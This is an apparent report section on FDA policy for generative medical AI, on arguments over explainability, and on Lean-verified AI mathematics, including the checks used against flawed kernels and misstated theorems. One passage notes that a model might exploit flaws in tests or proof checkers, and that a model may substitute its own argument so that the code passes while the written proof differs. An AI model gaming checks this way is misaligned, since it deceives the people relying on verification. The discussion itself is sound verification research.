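The FDA has been considering devices that generate text for several years but has not settled on a policy. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, devoted its first meeting to these devices in November 2024. A year later, the committee discussed chatbots that treat mental illness. The FDA had authorized no generative device for that purpose at the time.

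In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency received hundreds of responses. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency still planned to develop a policy.

The responses disagree about who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of these devices, because the companies that make them are best equipped to evaluate them. This is reasonable for faults in the model, but a hospital also influences how people use a device, and the Oxford trial suggests that a model can perform well alone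 and still fail when people use it.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the agency's authority extends to devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, individual states license doctors. If a "competency" approach means testing a model's general abilities, as an exam tests a doctor's, another problem is that researchers know much less about which abilities go together in a model than in a person.

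Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that millions of people use general consumer chatbots for triage, even when the company states that its chatbot is not intended for diagnosis. They suggest that these tools may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

Regulation by intended use works poorly when the main risk comes from a use that the company disclaims. A regulator could instead look at what people actually ask. Companies that keep records of conversations could, with suitable privacy protections, draw a random sample of health questions and have doctors grade the answers. This would solve part of the sampling problem described at the start of the report, because questions already asked are a real population to sample from, unlike future questions. The graders still wouldn't know which facts users left out or what they did with the advice.

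### Whether to require explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against requiring medical AI to explain its answers, a requirement that can seem attractive when nobody can test a model on everything people ask. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still unclear. They trust these drugs because evidence shows that patients who take them do better. On this view, a medical AI that has passed a good trial doesn't need an explanation either.

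IDx-DR fits this argument well because the FDA authorized it based on its trial, even though it doesn't explain its results. But few devices have the kind of evidence that London's comparison suggests. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis in which only 22 of 521 FDA-authorized AI devices had support from a randomized trial.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker for a general chatbot. A drug trial tests a fixed substance for a particular disease, whereas a chatbot changes with each update and receives a different question each time. The closest equivalent in medicine is off-label prescribing, in which a doctor uses a drug for a purpose that regulators haven't approved. Doctors who do this often have no good trial of that use and rely partly on what they know about how the drug works. Understanding the mechanism is therefore most valuable when trial evidence is lacking, as it usually is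 for a chatbot.

Supporters of explanations also argue that patients want them. In one survey cited by Hekler and Buettner, 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplained system that was more than 98% accurate. But when citizens' juries in the UK had to choose between accuracy and explanations in healthcare, 86% to 92% chose accuracy. These results are compatible because people can dislike an unexplained answer and still prefer it to a less accurate one.

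A review of ten studies found that explanations increased doctors' trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could increase or reduce trust in the other two, depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. But trust is the wrong thing to measure, because an explanation that makes a doctor trust a wrong answer is harmful. A better test would give doctors a mixture of right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject.

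The kind of explanation a regulator requires also matters. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods can't reliably explain individual medical decisions and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Mehmood and colleagues warn against taking a written rationale or a map of a model's attention at face value, and the earlier studies of addition and gene regulation support that warning.

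The law doesn't require a full account of a model's internals. Hekler and Buettner note that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices treats explainability as important but not mandatory. The EU's AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to describe what it can do to explain its outputs, so that people can oversee it properly.

Requiring more than a good trial would probably add little for a single-purpose device. For a general chatbot, it would be more useful to require reasons that a doctor can check without knowing what happened inside the model. If a system recommends a dose and cites the guideline behind it, the doctor can look it up and see whether it applies to the patient. Someone at home with chest pain is much less able to do this, and may not have time to try.

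## AI-written mathematics and machine-checked proofs

A doctor who looks up the guideline behind a model's recommended dose is checking the answer rather than the model. This works best in mathematics, because a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to decide whether it is right, so the reader doesn't have to know how the model works or how it did on similar problems.

### Finding a proof and checking one

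Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works.

The same was true of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra about polynomial maps. These maps take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another polynomial map can undo it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map can always undo the original.

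To refute the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematician needs only one polynomial map that has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant and sends two different points to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because the shared output could have come from either point. In 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample takes very little time to check, but that a brute-force search would probably never have found it.

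The counterexample doesn't show that Fable will be right next time, but each new answer can be checked separately. Such a check gives a stronger guarantee than the conformal ranges described earlier, which are right for a stated share of cases but may be wrong for any particular one.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most proofs are much longer and harder to check. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, lets a computer do the checking. Here is a small theorem in Lean, with its proof:

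```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if a is twice some whole number k, and b is twice some whole number m, then a + b is twice some whole number n. The last three lines prove it by setting n to k + m and using `omega`, a program that comes with Lean, to do the arithmetic. If the proof had set n to k × m instead, Lean would have rejected it.

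The Lean system depends on a small, trusted program called the kernel, which checks proofs from untrusted sources (Freer and Subramanian, *Lean*, 2026). A language model can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel accepts the result only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems.

A proof that Lean accepts on the hundredth attempt is therefore as good as one it accepts on the first, provided the kernel has no flaws. Elsewhere, repeated attempts make a success weaker evidence. If a company retrained a medical model until it passed a particular trial, for example, the model might have passed by luck.

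AI has also made it much easier to write proofs in Lean. According to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), an internal Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, before the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had finished formalizing a more modern proof. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their results.

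### Getting the statement right

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write it in Lean is

```
theorem fermat (x y z n : Nat) (h : n ≥ 3) :
    x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
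```

The statement that x³ + y³ = z³ has no solutions in the natural numbers is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel will therefore never accept a proof of it. Adding the conditions x > 0 and y > 0 makes the statement true.

The opposite mistake, making the statement too weak, is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally adds the condition n < 3 and leaves n ≥ 3 in place. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean accepts a one-line proof. A successful proof therefore rules out a false statement, but not one that is weaker than intended.

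A person who knows Lean would notice either mistake immediately in a statement this short. Research results can be much harder to read. Xena Project describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena Project knew of nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

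The Xena Project considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the theorem's list of groups is complete, because a gap would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra, because the theorem would still be true if one of the definitions accidentally let in too many groups.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

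The largest test of this approach so far began on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

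When a model fails on most problems, its users need a reliable way to recognize its successes. A model that correctly solved 372 of 4,000 problems and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 5% of the other 3,628 would produce 181 wrong proofs, about a third of all the proofs that look right. Mathematicians would have to read all 553 to find the wrong ones. If the model had to write formal proofs of the intended statements in Lean, Lean would reject the wrong ones automatically.

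OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The Xena Project confirms that none of the three came with Lean code, so the error had not passed a formal check.

The three withdrawals alone are weak evidence of how much safer the formalized papers are. All three trace back to one mistake, and because about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would have had about a 55% chance of landing in one without it. A better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, because that step doesn't follow from the one before it.

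A paper that comes with Lean code may still have an unchecked main theorem. Xena Project counted 290 OpenAI theorems with code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. In November, Xena Project noted that nobody had systematically checked the rest of the release, although it had no reason to expect failures.

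Lean checked only part of OpenAI's December 2026 work on four-dimensional spheres. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says, roughly, that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. A single exception disproves it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The six accompanying papers also claim, among other things, that there are infinitely many exceptions, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Readers can rely on Lean for the existence of an exception but need other evidence for the papers' further claims.

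### A true theorem with a wrong written proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the paper's written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this can happen with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean. That factorization is wrong, as we can see by setting x to 0, where the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

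This happens because the model's task is to produce code that Lean accepts. If it can't turn the written argument into valid code, it can still succeed by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs m + 5. The written proof uses the fact that the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all two-dimensional frequencies k is finite. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, so it needs one more derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

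They don't say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true. But Lean has checked the version of the lemma with five extra derivatives, so a mathematician who wants to use the version with four elsewhere has to check the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument covers every possible text, including ones whose meaning depends on the answer to an unsolvable problem. A mathematician can still compare one paper with its Lean code, though Bastounis and colleagues found that work delicate and very time-consuming.

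### How far to trust the checker

The manual for Lean distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the checker. It classes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is sensible, because a model that learned to exploit flaws in programming tests might also exploit flaws in a proof checker. The manual recommends four levels of checking:

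| Check | Problems it can catch |
|---|---|
| See whether Lean accepts the theorem | Mistakes and gaps in the theorem's own proof |
| List the axioms the proof uses | Gaps in earlier results, and extra assumptions |
| Run the stored proof through the kernel again | Code that added a theorem without proving it |
| Use a tool called comparator | Code that changes what the statement means or tampers with the computer |

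In Lean, an author can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof. Lean will still accept a later theorem that relies on the unfinished result, but the gap will appear in that theorem's list of axioms.

To use comparator, a person writes the intended statement in a separate file. The tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, then checks that it proves exactly that statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The person still has to write the statement correctly.

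These checks are mechanical but can need a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to check it. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean's developers reported on flaws in the kernel twice in August 2026, and have since added four more kernels, so that a false theorem would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of the four, under close human supervision, and proved that its checking method is consistent, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. That kernel can check Mathlib, Lean's main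 library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

Several kernels provide much better protection if their flaws are independent. Two of the new kernels use the same checking method in different programming languages. Together they protect against an error in either language's compiler, but they would share any error in the method, which is why the consistency proof is valuable.

One small audit suggests that inaccurate descriptions of machine-checked proofs are a bigger problem than errors in the kernels that check them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website rechecked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

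### Proofs about software

The same method can show that a program behaves correctly, as long as someone can state what correct behaviour is. In a talk, de Moura (2026, *Lean*) described how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used file-compression program, from C into Lean. The AI then proved the translated code correct for every possible input, which testing could not do.

A natural requirement for such a program is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original:

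decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

This property is important, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Someone who wants smaller files has to require them separately. A proof about the Lean version also doesn't apply to the C version that most people use.

A proof may also hold only under certain conditions. Suppose Lean accepts a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error as long as it runs one task at a time and its input stays within a set size. The program could still fail if it ran several tasks at once, because two tasks might change the same memory. Even without memory errors, the program may calculate the wrong result.

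Even so, a proof that holds only up to a certain input size covers far more inputs than testing can. If the limit were only 16 bytes, the proof would cover all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, though it wouldn't cover an input of 17 bytes.

A company can therefore use a language model to write software without first establishing that the model is a reliable programmer, as long as it checks the specification and the proof. This doesn't help with a chatbot's medical advice, because nobody can write a formal definition of a correct diagnosis for every patient.

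### When the answer key is wrong

For most scientific questions, no program like Lean can check a model's answer, so researchers compare it with an expert's. This becomes a problem when the model is more accurate than the expert.

Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of 50 questions. This hardly changes the result for a model that gets half the questions right. But a perfect model would score 94%, and the test would wrongly rank it below a model that repeated the three human mistakes and got everything else right, which would score 100%.

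Rechecking only the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree misses those where both give the same wrong answer, because graders mark that answer correct. They can catch some of these cases by also rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct, or by asking another expert to solve the problem without seeing either answer.

Medical tests have the same weakness. In the triage study described earlier, a doctor who reviewed some of the hardest answers often disagreed with the answer key. The weakness is harder to fix in medicine than in physics because two doctors may disagree about how urgent a case is without either having made a clear mistake, while physicists who disagree about a calculation can usually find the wrong step.

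Formal proofs could settle some disputes in physics, but only those about what follows from the equations. Lean could confirm that the formula for the falling bowling ball follows from the equations, but measurements are needed to show whether air resistance is small enough to ignore.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Lean can check a proof without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. Mathematicians can still use the result, but they can't easily adapt the proof's method to other problems. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quotes mathematicians who advise OpenAI as calling the release "The beginning, not the completion". OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results.

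Formalizing more mathematics doesn't necessarily improve understanding. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize the subject, but warns that rushing to formalize everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. For example, if every AI system writes its own definitions, a mathematician may have to study thousands of lines of code to find out whether a word has the same meaning in two libraries.

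Lean also can't show whether a paper's author understands it, since a model can write both the paper and the Lean code. A journal or conference could check by asking the author to explain the work.

An author could still memorize an AI-written explanation, but would find it harder to fake an answer to an unexpected question, such as where the proof would fail without one of its assumptions.
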